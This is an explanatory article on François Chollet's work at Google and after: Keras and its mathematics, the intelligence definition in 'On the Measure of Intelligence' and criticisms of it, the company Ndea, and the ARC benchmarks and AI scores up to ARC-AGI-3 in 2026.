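# François Chollet at Google: Keras, "On the Measure of Intelligence" and ARC

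## What did François Chollet do at Google, and what came after?

François Chollet is a French software engineer and AI researcher who worked at Google from 2015 to November 2024. Programmers know Chollet for creating Keras, an open-source Python library for building and training neural networks. Chollet is also known to many AI researchers for a 2019 paper, "On the Measure of Intelligence", which proposed a definition of intelligence and a set of puzzles, ARC, to test for it. In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize, a public competition on those puzzles. They also founded a research company, Ndea.

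Chollet was interested in the theory of intelligence before he created Keras, a popular code library. In PyImageSearch's *An interview with François Chollet* (2018), he described wanting to know how intelligence works, reading up on neuropsychology, and finding no real answers there. He then turned to developmental cognitive robotics, a small field that uses robots and AI to test models of how human thinking develops. He later worked on computer vision and language processing, and Keras came out of the language work.

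A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, arranged in layers. Training means adjusting those values on examples until the network's outputs are close to the right ones, and deep learning is machine learning that uses networks with many layers. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one); developers often train it further for dialogue, reasoning or action. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but most people who use the term mean AI that can handle roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks humans can, including tasks its makers didn't prepare it for.

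### How Keras works

Keras users build a model by stacking layers, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. A layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. The most common kind, a dense layer, consists of units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, sums the results, adds a number called a bias, and passes the total through a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero. Gupta, Gordon and Allison (2018) used seven statements of code in *Standardizing on Keras*: one to create the model, three to add layers, and one each to compile, train and evaluate it.

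For example, a model that reads handwritten digits might take images of 28 by 28 pixels, so its input is 784 numbers. A hidden layer of 128 units needs 784 × 128 = 100,352 weights plus 128 biases, or 100,480 parameters. The output layer has 10 units, one per digit, and needs 128 × 10 = 1,280 weights plus 10 biases, or 1,290 parameters. The model has 101,770 parameters in total, which all start at uninformative values (random weights and zero biases).

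The "compile" command sets the loss, a formula that measures how wrong a prediction is, and the optimizer, the rule for changing the parameters in response. For digits, the usual loss is cross-entropy, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct digit.

Then "fit" runs a loop:

1. **Prediction.** The model turns an image into ten probabilities. Suppose the image is a 7 and the untrained model gives every digit about 0.1.
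2. **Error.** The loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. (Had the model given the 7 a probability of 0.9, the loss would be about 0.11.)
3. **Gradient.** Keras has the underlying software work out, for each of the 101,770 parameters, how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed. At the output layer the arithmetic is easy to follow. The gradient for the 7's raw score is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, and for each other digit's score it is +0.1.
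4. **Update.** The optimizer moves each parameter a little way against its gradient. In the simplest version, *w* becomes *w* − *η* × (gradient), where *η* is a small step size. The score for 7 goes up and the others go down.

In practice, Keras averages the gradient over a batch of images, 32 by default. The standard training set has 60,000 digits, so one pass through it takes 1,875 updates. After a handful of passes, the user calls "evaluate" to measure accuracy on images the model hasn't seen, and "predict" to apply the model to new ones. Predicting involves only step 1, so the parameters stay fixed, and the user picks the digit with the highest probability.

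Keras let users apply all of this mathematics, none of which Chollet invented, with a few readable lines of code. They could still take over parts of the process later. Users who need a network with branches can connect layers in a graph instead of a stack, and those who dislike the standard training loop can replace a single training step and keep the rest.

### From side project to Keras 3

Few deep learning tools were easy to use in early 2015, according to Chollet's account on PyImageSearch. Caffe suited image networks and not much else. Torch 7 was decent but required the Lua language, which had none of Python's data tools. Chollet liked Theano, a Python library, very much, but users "had to write everything from scratch". Chollet was then working on question-answering, which required recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence one item at a time). Support for those barely existed.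 Chollet's website also lists a question-answering site from 2014–2015 that ran a Google search and fed the extracts to a small language model.

Chollet wrote Keras as a library on top of Theano. Its GitHub repository dates from 28 March 2015, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. By Chollet's account, Keras was the first Python deep-learning library to support both recurrent and image networks. Chollet joined Google shortly after the release, so Keras began as a personal project and only later became part of a Google job.

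Keras gradually became the way most people were meant to use TensorFlow, Google's own deep-learning library. On 6 December 2018, Gupta and colleagues, writing for the TensorFlow team, announced that Keras would be the standard high-level interface in TensorFlow 2.0. This gave users one recommended way to build a model, with direct access to TensorFlow's tools for training across many machines and putting finished models on phones.

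It also meant that there were two versions of Keras, the independent package and one inside TensorFlow called tf.keras. The TensorFlow team explained, accurately, that Keras was a specification which several programs could implement, but not everybody found this helpful. PyImageSearch's *Keras vs. tf.keras* (2019) opens with an email from a reader who had thought Keras was a separate package and no longer knew which one to use. The independent package then dropped its other engines, and from version 2.4 it ran on TensorFlow alone. That cleared up some of the confusion, but it tied Keras users to one company's framework just as many researchers were choosing PyTorch, a rival library from Facebook.

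Keras 3, a full rewrite released in November 2023, undid that. The same model can now run on TensorFlow, PyTorch or JAX (another Google library for numerical computing), and the Keras team promised in its announcement that users could save a model under one and reload it under another. This works unchanged for models that use only built-in layers, but custom layers written with TensorFlow's own commands have to be converted first. Results differ slightly between frameworks because rounding differences add up over a long training run and each framework generates random numbers differently. TensorFlow has used Keras 3 by default since version 2.16, though users with old code can install the previous version of Keras under another name.

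In the 2018 interview, Chollet said Keras had over 250,000 users. The 2023 Keras announcement gave a figure of over 2.5 million developers, and Google gave "over two million users" in 2024. The project's Keras download page gives "nearly three million", which is undated but appears in wording that goes back at least to 2024. None of these figures comes with a counting method, so the apparent dip between 2023 and 2024 probably means nothing. The figures support a roughly tenfold rise after 2018, but little more.

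Keras was still active in 2026. Guo (2026), in *Keras Community Newsletter*, listed new ready-made models, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS and several of the Chinese Qwen models. The newsletter also listed a finer-grained way of compressing a model's weights to four bits each and a command for exporting models to phones. Version 3.14.0 followed on 2 April, as Weekly Project News reported, and version 3.15.1 on 29 July. Good First Issue's *keras-team repositories* shows code changes in mid-August and 64,232 GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks. Because stars mostly accumulate over the years, they are a poor guide to how many people start new projects in Keras today.

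### Google's work and Chollet's own

Chollet worked mainly on Keras at Google, but also lists contributing to TensorFlow from 2015 to 2021. Chollet's papers include DeepMath (2016), which used neural networks to pick out the known facts most likely to help prove a given theorem, and work on machine translation with several other Google researchers. Chollet also designed Xception, an image-recognition network built on a version of the usual image-processing layer that needs less computation.

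The essays on the same website, such as "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" (2017) and "What Worries Me About AI" (2018), are personal writing and shouldn't be read as Google's position. Chollet had written about at least one of their themes before joining Google, in a 2012 essay called "The Singularity Is Not Coming." The 2019 paper falls between company work and personal writing, because Chollet published it as research while at Google but it argues for Chollet's own theory.

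There is no evidence that Chollet held a post in Google's responsible-AI work, the teams that deal with bias, misuse and similar harms. Neither Chollet's own list of roles nor Google's farewell statement mentions one. In the 2018 interview, PyImageSearch asked about good intentions going wrong, and Chollet called the use of inaccurate and unaccountable decision systems by companies and governments "a pressing concern". Chollet was giving an opinion as somebody who built software tools, so the remark isn't evidence of a responsible-AI post.

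### The departure

Google announced Chollet's departure on 13 November 2024. In *Farewell and thank you for the continued partnership, Francois Chollet!*, Google vice-presidents Jia and Amatriain (2024) credited Keras with a part in Waymo's self-driving cars and in the recommendations of YouTube, Netflix and Spotify. They wrote that Chollet would keep contributing to Keras from outside Google and "overseeing its roadmap".

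Chollet said he was leaving to start a new company but gave no details at the time. Neowin's *Google loses yet another AI pioneer as Keras creator leaves* mentioned his departure alongside that of Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who had left Google the year before to speak freely about AI's dangers. The two departures are only loosely comparable, since Chollet left to build something. Jeff Carpenter took over the Keras team at Google, and Chollet called him an ideal successor, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher François Chollet leaves Google, Keras stays*.

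Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the Keras roadmap Chollet still oversees. His website lists him as "project lead, 2015-present". In the February 2026 newsletter, Guo mentions him only as a guest in a video about the library's tenth birthday, and the routine announcements come from the team.

### Ndea

Chollet and Knoop announced their company, Ndea, on 15 January 2025. The name joins two Greek words, *ennoia* (intuitive understanding) and *dianoia* (logical reasoning). The company's first goal is to merge deep learning with program synthesis, according to *Ndea*, its profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator. The larger aim is AGI that can make its own discoveries, and beyond that "a factory for rapid scientific advancement". Y Combinator accepted Ndea into its Winter 2026 group and lists a team of 15. That is a very small team for such an aim, so Ndea's success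 depends almost entirely on having a better method than the big laboratories.

Program synthesis means searching for a short program that reproduces a set of examples. Suppose the list 3, 1, 2 should become 1, 2, 3, and the list 5, 4 should become 4, 5. Both "sort the list" and "move the first item to the end" fit these examples. A third example, in which 2, 3, 1 becomes 1, 2, 3, rules out moving the first item. A table that stores the three answers would also fit, but it would be useless on a fourth list, so the search should prefer short programs. A successful search needs only a handful of examples, and the resulting program handles lists of any length.

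The search is hard because there are so many candidate programs. With 20 basic operations, there are 3.2 million possible five-step programs and about 10 trillion ten-step ones. Ndea's approach, which Chollet calls "deep learning-guided program synthesis", uses a neural network to guide the search so that it can skip most of the candidates. The founders acknowledge that this is a bet. The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* reported their view that program synthesis stood about where deep learning had stood in 2012, just before its rapid rise.

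*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet et al., 2026), a conference paper, is the most substantial research to appear with Ndea's name on it. It describes a system that makes up its own small programming language. One neural network reads the examples and writes a program as a string of learned symbols, and a second carries them out one at a time. Because both parts are neural networks, the system can improve a draft program much as "fit" adjusts weights. It runs the draft on the examples, measures the error, and adjusts the program slightly in the direction that reduces it.

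The tests used sequences of 20 symbols. In one, the researchers trained models to shift a sequence by one to five places, then tested them on shifts of six to ten. A standard network that reads the examples and answers directly got every familiar shift right and none of the longer ones. Retraining that kind of network on the new examples didn't help. In another test, the models learned single operations and then had to chain two together. The same two methods scored 13% and 14%. The new system's first guesses were hardly better, scoring zero on the longer shifts and 17% on the chained operations. Macfarlane and colleagues reported strong results on all three of their tests of this kind only when the system revised its program step by step. This is decent evidence for searching while solving a problem, but only on toy problems. It is thin evidence about Ndea as a whole, because only one of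 the four authors, Clément Bonnet, works there.

Ndea also produces a podcast, *Abstract Synthesis*, in which researchers discuss their papers on program synthesis. The company's plan seems to have grown more radical since 2025, when the founders described deep learning and program synthesis as equal partners. On 3 April 2026 Ndea quoted Chollet as saying that it wants to create "a new branch of machine learning" that people could use instead of deep learning. The quotation comes from a podcast interview, Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*. Its chapter list describes the method, which Chollet calls Symbolic Descent, as replacing neural networks with compact symbolic programs. The system in the conference paper is still made of neural networks, so it can't be quite what Chollet has in mind. As of December 2026 Ndea has apparently released no model or product,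 and no technical description of Symbolic Descent that outsiders could test.

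## How does "On the Measure of Intelligence" define and test intelligence?

Ndea's interest in learning from a handful of examples goes back to Chollet's criticism of how researchers judged AI in the 2010s. They mostly measured skill at tasks such as chess, Go or video games. Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that this is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can make a system more skilled without making it more intelligent. They can either build in knowledge by hand, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, or supply practically unlimited training data.

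The paper's main example of achieving skill through large amounts of data is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Then OpenAI let the public play against it, and within days non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably. It also handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. In principle, a developer could "solve" any game that can generate endless data without anything resembling thought, by using a big enough table that pairs each game situation with a good move.

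A person's skill at chess is decent evidence of intelligence, because nobody is born knowing the game and a good player must have learned it with abilities that also work on other tasks. We can't infer the same about a machine that reached that skill in a different way.

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", given the system's priors (the relevant knowledge it starts with), its experience, and how far the tasks force it to go beyond that experience. In 2007, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had condensed about 70 definitions of intelligence into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The "wide range" suggests learning, since nobody can prepare for every environment, but the definition doesn't account for what the agent knew or practised beforehand. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* concludes from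 Chollet's definition that AGI is a system that learns as efficiently as humans do, and rejects the popular definition based on automating most economically valuable work.

The new situations also have to be new to the developer. An engineer who has seen an IQ test can write a program that passes it, but the result then reflects the engineer's intelligence. Chollet uses the term "developer-aware generalization" for the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered.

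### The formula

The formal version separates the system that learns from the program it produces. A task presents situations, scores the responses and returns feedback. An intelligent system writes a skill program, which turns situations into responses. The system then revises itself after each round of feedback. The sequence of situations, responses and feedback is called the curriculum. When training ends, the last skill program responds to new situations without the intelligent system, and its average score is its skill. In the digit-reading example above, the intelligent system is the network plus its training procedure, and the skill program is the trained network with its parameters fixed.

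Chollet puts knowledge and difficulty on one scale using a quantity from algorithmic information theory. The algorithmic complexity of a string, *H*(*s*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity because "print 0 a million times" is a short program. The results of a million coin flips almost always need a program about a million bits long. *H*(*s* | *t*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *s* when given *t* as input, so it is small if *t* contains most of *s*. Programs are strings too, so *H* can also express how far one program is from another.

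Let *Sol* be the shortest skill program that is good enough at the task, and *IS*₀ the system before training. Priors are the fraction of *Sol* that the starting system already accounts for:

$$P=\frac{H(Sol)-H(Sol\mid IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

Only relevant knowledge counts. A system that starts with an encyclopedia pays almost nothing for the articles that have no bearing on the task.

Experience adds up, over the training steps *t*, how much each step's data could have told the system about the solution:

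$$E=\frac{1}{H(Sol)}\sum_t\left[H(Sol\mid IS_t)-H(Sol\mid IS_t,data_t)\right]$$

If a system fails to absorb information and needs to see it again, that information counts again. In a hundred steps of training, only the first ten count for a system that has everything it needs by then, while all hundred count for a system that needs them all.

Generalization difficulty is how much of the solution is still missing after the system's starting knowledge and the lessons of the training examples:

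$$GD=\frac{H(Sol\mid TrainSol,IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

Here *TrainSol* is the shortest program that does perfectly on the training situations. (The paper's prose calls *GD* the fraction "explained" by training, but the formula gives the unexplained fraction. The formula must be what Chollet meant, since he also writes that a task has zero difficulty when the training solution already suffices.)

The simplest program that fits the examples isn't good enough, because handling unexpected cases takes extra code. Chollet gives the example of labelled points on a line. The point −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", so the rule "true if above zero" fits both. But that rule mislabels a new point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stored the old points and copied the label of the nearest one would have labelled it correctly.

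The full definition, for a system that has to reach a set level of skill, is as follows (in slightly simpler notation than the paper's):

$$I=\underset{T}{\text{mean}}\;\Big(\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}\Pr(C)\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T+E_{T,C}}\Big)$$

The most important part of the formula is the fraction on the right, which divides difficulty by the sum of priors and experience. The sum runs over every curriculum *C* that gets the system to the skill threshold *θ*, and Pr(*C*) is the probability of that curriculum, so a system that succeeds only half the time loses half its score. The weight *ω* is the value the evaluator places on each task *T*, and "mean" is the average over all tasks in the scope.

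In a simplified example with one task, no weights and training that always succeeds, the shortest solution is 100 bits long. The starting system accounts for 30 of those bits, so *P* = 0.3. Given the training solution as well, 40 bits remain unexplained, so *GD* = 0.4. A fast learner takes in 30 bits of relevant information (*E* = 0.3) and scores 0.4 / (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.67. A slow learner has to see the same 30 bits three times (*E* = 0.9) and scores 0.4 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.33, though both end up equally skilled. Neither has to find the shortest solution, since a longer program that works is enough. A system with the answer built in has *GD* = 0 and scores 0, however well it performs.

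As written, the formula doesn't include computing power, so it could give a high score to a program that blindly tried trillions of candidate solutions, as long as it needed few examples. Chollet mentions computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions, but chose to focus on information. The people who run ARC later began to count computing cost as well, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the test.

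### The original ARC

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is Chollet's attempt to turn this into a test. It has 1,000 puzzles, made mostly by hand: 400 for training, 400 in a public evaluation set, and 200 in a private one that developers never see. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which some rule turns the input into the output. The test-taker then gets a new input and has to build its output, including choosing the height and width. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 squares and use ten colours. The test-taker gets three attempts per test grid, and a single wrong square makes an attempt wrong. The score is the fraction of puzzles solved.

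The puzzles are supposed to need only what humans are born with or nearly so. For a list of that, Chollet turned to Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology, which describes four systems:

- objects, which hold together, persist when hidden, and affect each other by contact;
- agents, which have goals and pursue them efficiently;
- small numbers, which people can compare, add and subtract;
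- basic geometry, such as distance, symmetry, and inside versus outside.

Words and arrows are out, because people have to learn them.

Here is a made-up puzzle in the ARC style, with B for blue, R for red and dots for black:

```
            Input          Output

Example 1   B B . . .      R R . . .
            B . . B .      R . . B .
            . . . . .      . . . . .

Example 2   B . . . .      B . . . .
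            B . . B B      B . . R R
            . . . B B      . . . R R

Test        B B . . B      ?
            . . . B B
            B . . B B
```

In the first example, the shape that turns red is the leftmost one, the only one touching the top edge, and the largest. In the second example, the leftmost shape touches the top edge but stays blue, so the rule is probably "turn the largest shape red". In the test grid, the five-square shape on the right turns red, and the pair and the single square stay blue.

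A solver using the rule "turn every shape of three or more squares red" would produce the same grid and get full marks. That rule would fail on a grid with one shape of three squares and another of five. *GD* is meant to measure the gap between a rule that fits the examples and one that also handles the next case.

Solving the puzzle also requires a preference for simple rules, because infinitely many complicated rules fit both examples. This preference isn't on the list of four, but *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) counts it among ARC's assumptions.

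The puzzle format was awkward for the deep learning of the time because a standard image network requires inputs and outputs of a fixed size. Lange, in *On “On the Measure of Intelligence” by F. Chollet (2019)*, ran into this problem immediately when trying the puzzles soon after their release. Chollet recommended program synthesis, using a small language of operations based on Core Knowledge and submitting the outputs of the best three programs.

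ARC applies the theory by trying to hold priors and experience constant. Each puzzle has only a few example pairs, which limits experience with it. Relying on Core Knowledge is supposed to equalize test-takers' priors, and the private set keeps developers from preparing answers. But nobody computes *P*, *E* or *GD* for a test-taker, and every puzzle has the same weight, so solving a hard one counts no more than solving an easy one.

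### Objections to the definition

Nobody can compute *H* in general. The length of any working program gives an upper limit, but no general method can show that a shorter one doesn't exist. The logician Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, pointed out that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of *H*, and that Chollet proves no theorems with *H*.

Gurevich's other technical objection is more serious. *GD* can depend heavily on the choice of programming language. Chollet correctly noted that switching languages changes *H*, the length of the shortest program, by no more than a constant. But *GD* is one *H* divided by another, and adding a constant to both can change the ratio greatly. Gurevich imagines a task with *GD* = 1/100 in one language, which makes it extremely easy. In a second language, where every program is a million bits longer, the same task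 has *GD* = 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost exactly 1, which makes it extremely hard.

Gurevich grants that one could settle on a single language with little built into it, and he doubts that the approach depends much on the mathematics anyway. Chollet asked only for a "computable approximation", and suggested estimating a puzzle's difficulty from how well people do on it. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tried other proxies, such as sorting ARC puzzles into types to study their difficulty and retraining models to see how efficiently they pick up new skills. So the formula is useful as an exact statement of what should count for and against a system, but it can't give a real system a score, and the bit counts in the example above had to be invented.

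The choice of tasks and weights is subjective and can change which system scores higher. Suppose system A scores 0.6 on visual puzzles and 0.2 on learning languages, and system B scores 0.3 and 0.4. If each task has a weight of 0.5, A leads 0.40 to 0.35. If the weight on languages triples to 1.5, B leads 0.75 to 0.60. Chollet accepts this. In his view, every scale of intelligence depends on some set of tasks, so evaluators who call one system "more intelligent" than another should say which set they mean.

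ARC uses only tasks that humans can do, which Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, finds somewhat anthropocentric. Chollet argues that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary", because human intelligence is itself specialized. He compares it to physical fitness. A very fit person can climb, swim and play basketball, but can't survive on Venus. Likewise, people are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when the goal is the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point. This is a good reason to judge human-like AI on human tasks, but such tasks can't credit a system that learns quickly in a domain where humans are hopeless. Chollet doesn't deny that such a system could exist or be valuable.

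Chen also asks how to rank two students when one learns faster at first and the other overtakes near the end. The formula can handle that, because it fixes a skill threshold: the first student may win at 90% and the second at 99%. Chen's other case is harder to answer. Children learn some things better than adults, so on this definition people would get less intelligent as they grow up. Adults' relevant knowledge does count against them in the formula, through *P*. (Chen also describes the definition as assuming unlimited data, which is close to the reverse of Chollet's view.)

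Several of these objections involve the question of what Chollet's definition describes. Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, asked Gurevich what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. Chollet had written in 2019 that many definitions may be valid and that his was meant to be useful for research. That is a reasonable defence of a research tool, but it would be a weak basis for telling someone with a different definition that a machine isn't intelligent.

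### Does an ARC score measure intelligence?

An ARC score is the fraction of puzzles solved, so it measures skill, which the paper warns against relying on. Hackett makes this objection at length in *The biggest mistake in AI research*. Two systems with the same score may have had very different amounts of practice. Making every puzzle new is meant to limit how much practice helps, but developers can guess what kinds of puzzles are coming and generate thousands of similar ones to train on, as later competitors did. Hackett thinks this problem may be unavoidable, because developers who know enough about a test to build something that can pass it also know enough to prepare for it. This seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since some tests are harder to predict than others, but it is a fair description of ARC's problem.

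Chollet anticipated some of these problems, acknowledging in the paper that 1,000 puzzles with overlapping ideas might be open to shortcuts and proposing public competitions to find them. He also acknowledges that ARC doesn't quantify generalization difficulty, that all-or-nothing scoring is crude, and that psychologists may be wrong about which knowledge is innate. The evidence on human performance was also limited. The paper reports that at least one of three "high-IQ humans" solved each puzzle.

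The paper's most serious concession is that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict anything else. Chollet speculated that a human-level ARC solver could learn a wide range of everyday tasks from a few demonstrations, but added that this might prove as wrong as the old hopes for chess. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, likewise warns that the test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

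There is also some evidence that a correct grid can overstate what a system has learned. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) gave five recent models the 400 original training puzzles, then asked them to use each rule in five other ways. The models had to write the rule as a program, tell valid examples from invalid ones, make up a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. They produced the right grid for 63% to 89% of the puzzles, but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58%. Some of that drop comes from requiring a pass on every test, since a model that passed each one 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. The researchers also ran most of the models at low reasoning settings. Still, models often contradicted a rule they had themselves written down correctly, which combining the tests doesn't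 explain. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. The researchers didn't formally study people on the new puzzles, so it's hard to say how far below human performance that is.

"On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019) suggests a test format that would fit its definition of intelligence more closely. The test-taker could keep asking for new inputs to the same puzzle, getting feedback on each answer, until it was reliably right. Its score would be the amount of feedback it needed.

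## How did the ARC Prize begin, and how have AI systems scored?

The 2019 paper proposed public competitions as a way to find ARC's weak points, and Chollet ran the first one in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. The winning program tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted the examples, and it solved 20% of the hidden puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues reported in *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) that the record had risen to only 33% by mid-2024. Language models did far worse. Chollet said that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in mid-2024, scored 5%, in a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2024).

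Chollet and Knoop launched the ARC Prize on 11 June 2024 because, they wrote, "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed" (quoted in Melanie Mitchell's newsletter, *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, 2024). They complained that every notable AI system relied on the same approach, LLMs built with deep learning alone. ARC Prize (2024) repeated this complaint six months later.

The prize pool was about $1 million. A team that could solve 85% of 100 hidden puzzles would win $500,000 according to Mitchell, or $600,000 according to the organizers' later report. Online workers had scored about 85% on the easier training puzzles. Entries ran on Kaggle's machines, with limited computing time and no internet access. These restrictions kept the hidden puzzles from leaking but also excluded the strongest commercial models, which run only on their makers' servers. Winners had to publish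 their code.

Over 1,400 teams entered in 2024, and none reached 85%. MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but won no prize because it chose not to publish its code. The ARChitects won first prize with 53.5%.

### Learning during the test

The ARChitects' system kept learning during the test. This is a form of test-time adaptation, in which a system searches, reasons or retrains on a new puzzle while solving it. An ordinary trained network answers straight away, without changing its parameters.

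The ARChitects used test-time training, which means retraining the model on each new puzzle. They started with a language model that read grids as text and had already been trained on many ARC-style puzzles. In the usual version of this method, the system turns each new puzzle's example pairs into a small training set. The made-up puzzle above, in which the largest shape turns red, has two example pairs, so the system can hide the output of one and train on producing it with the other as a guide. To get more data, the system can rotate and mirror the grids (eight versions) and swap the ten colours around (10! = 3,628,800 ways), which makes about 29 million variants of each exercise. The positions and colours change, but the structure of the rule ("the largest shape changes colour") stays the same.

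The system then adjusts the model's weights on a sample of these variants, using the same kind of training loop as Keras's "fit". It answers the test grid in several orientations, returns the answers to the original orientation, and submits the most consistent ones. Chollet and colleagues credited much of that year's progress to test-time training and to program search guided by neural networks.

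Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had already scored surprisingly well by combining an ordinary LLM with search. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), Greenblatt described having GPT-4o write about 5,000 Python programs per puzzle and running them all on the examples. GPT-4o then made about 3,000 attempts to repair the twelve most promising programs. Greenblatt chose which answers to submit by a vote among the programs that got every example right.

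This solved 50% of a sample of 100 public test puzzles, give or take about 5 points, and 37% without the repairs. Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 points, and Greenblatt estimated that reaching 70% this way would take about 2 million programs per puzzle. The entry wasn't eligible for the prize, because GPT-4o is a closed model and the method used over 1,000 times as much computing as earlier work. The public puzzles had been online for years, so GPT-4o might have been trained on them. But that can't explain most of the result, because a version with 2,048 programs per puzzle scored 43% when ARC Prize tested it on unpublished puzzles.

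OpenAI's o3, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, scored much higher in December 2024. ARC Prize tested it on 100 "semi-private" puzzles, which are unpublished but must be sent to a company's servers to test its model. According to Chollet's account in Willison, o3 scored 75.7% within the public leaderboard's $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, an average gain of about 1.6 percentage points each time the computing doubled.

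The smaller run cost about $20 a puzzle at the price first reported. If cost rose in proportion to computing, the larger run cost about $3,400 a puzzle. The larger run passed the 85% mark but couldn't win the prize, because o3 was not open and was too expensive to run. Chollet still called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities".

### ARC-AGI-2

The following month, Chollet and Knoop turned the prize into a non-profit foundation, with Greg Kamradt as its president. In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. The grids look the same, but the designers tried to leave out puzzles that blind search could solve. Many of the new puzzles combine several rules or use a rule that changes with its context. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 training puzzles and 120 puzzles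 in each of its public, semi-private and fully private evaluation sets. A solver gets two attempts at each test grid.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people without any training could still solve every puzzle in the foundation's human study. Each puzzle is therefore within human reach, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100%.

The best entry in 2025 scored 24.03%, at a computing cost of 20 cents a puzzle. It came from NVARC, a team from the chip company NVIDIA, which trained a small model of 4 billion parameters on synthetic puzzles and then used test-time training. The limits on computing were one reason for the low score, but they can't have been the main one, because the winning score rose to 91% a year later on the same kind of hardware. The open models available in 2025 were probably too weak to make good use of that hardware. Entrants get four mid-range graphics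 cards for twelve hours. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, a newer model with 27 billion parameters can write about 62,000 tokens per test grid in that time, which is enough for one long attempt but not two.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched on 25 March 2026, replaces puzzles with 135 small games, 25 of them public. At each step, a player gets a 64×64 grid of coloured squares and a list of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to find out both by acting.

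The score compares the number of actions a player uses on each level with the number used by people seeing the game for the first time. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as this human baseline. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that later levels count for more. In a six-level game with weights of 1 to 6, which add up to 21, a player that matched the baseline on the first level and then got stuck would score 1/21, or about 5%. The baseline is demanding, as OpenAI estimated from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

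Every score also depends on the harness, the software around a model that stores its notes, passes it observations and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness is deliberately generic and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. A provider adapter uses the model company's own system to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and to summarize long histories. The table gives 2026 scores under each setup.

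| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize published the May figures in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the July figure in *Results* and the September figures in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The last two rows come from a news report, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which also lists Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% as the highest score on the standard harness.

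ARC Prize's team reviewed 160 recordings of the May models to find out why they failed. Most often, a model identified what an action did but couldn't use that to form a plan. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified that one action rotated a bucket and another poured paint, but not that it needed to turn the bucket before dipping it. GPT-5.5 often misidentified a game as an old one, such as Breakout. Running GPT-5.5 cost about $10,000, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* (2026).

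Some of this was due to the harness. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI researchers explain that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It kept the model's past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

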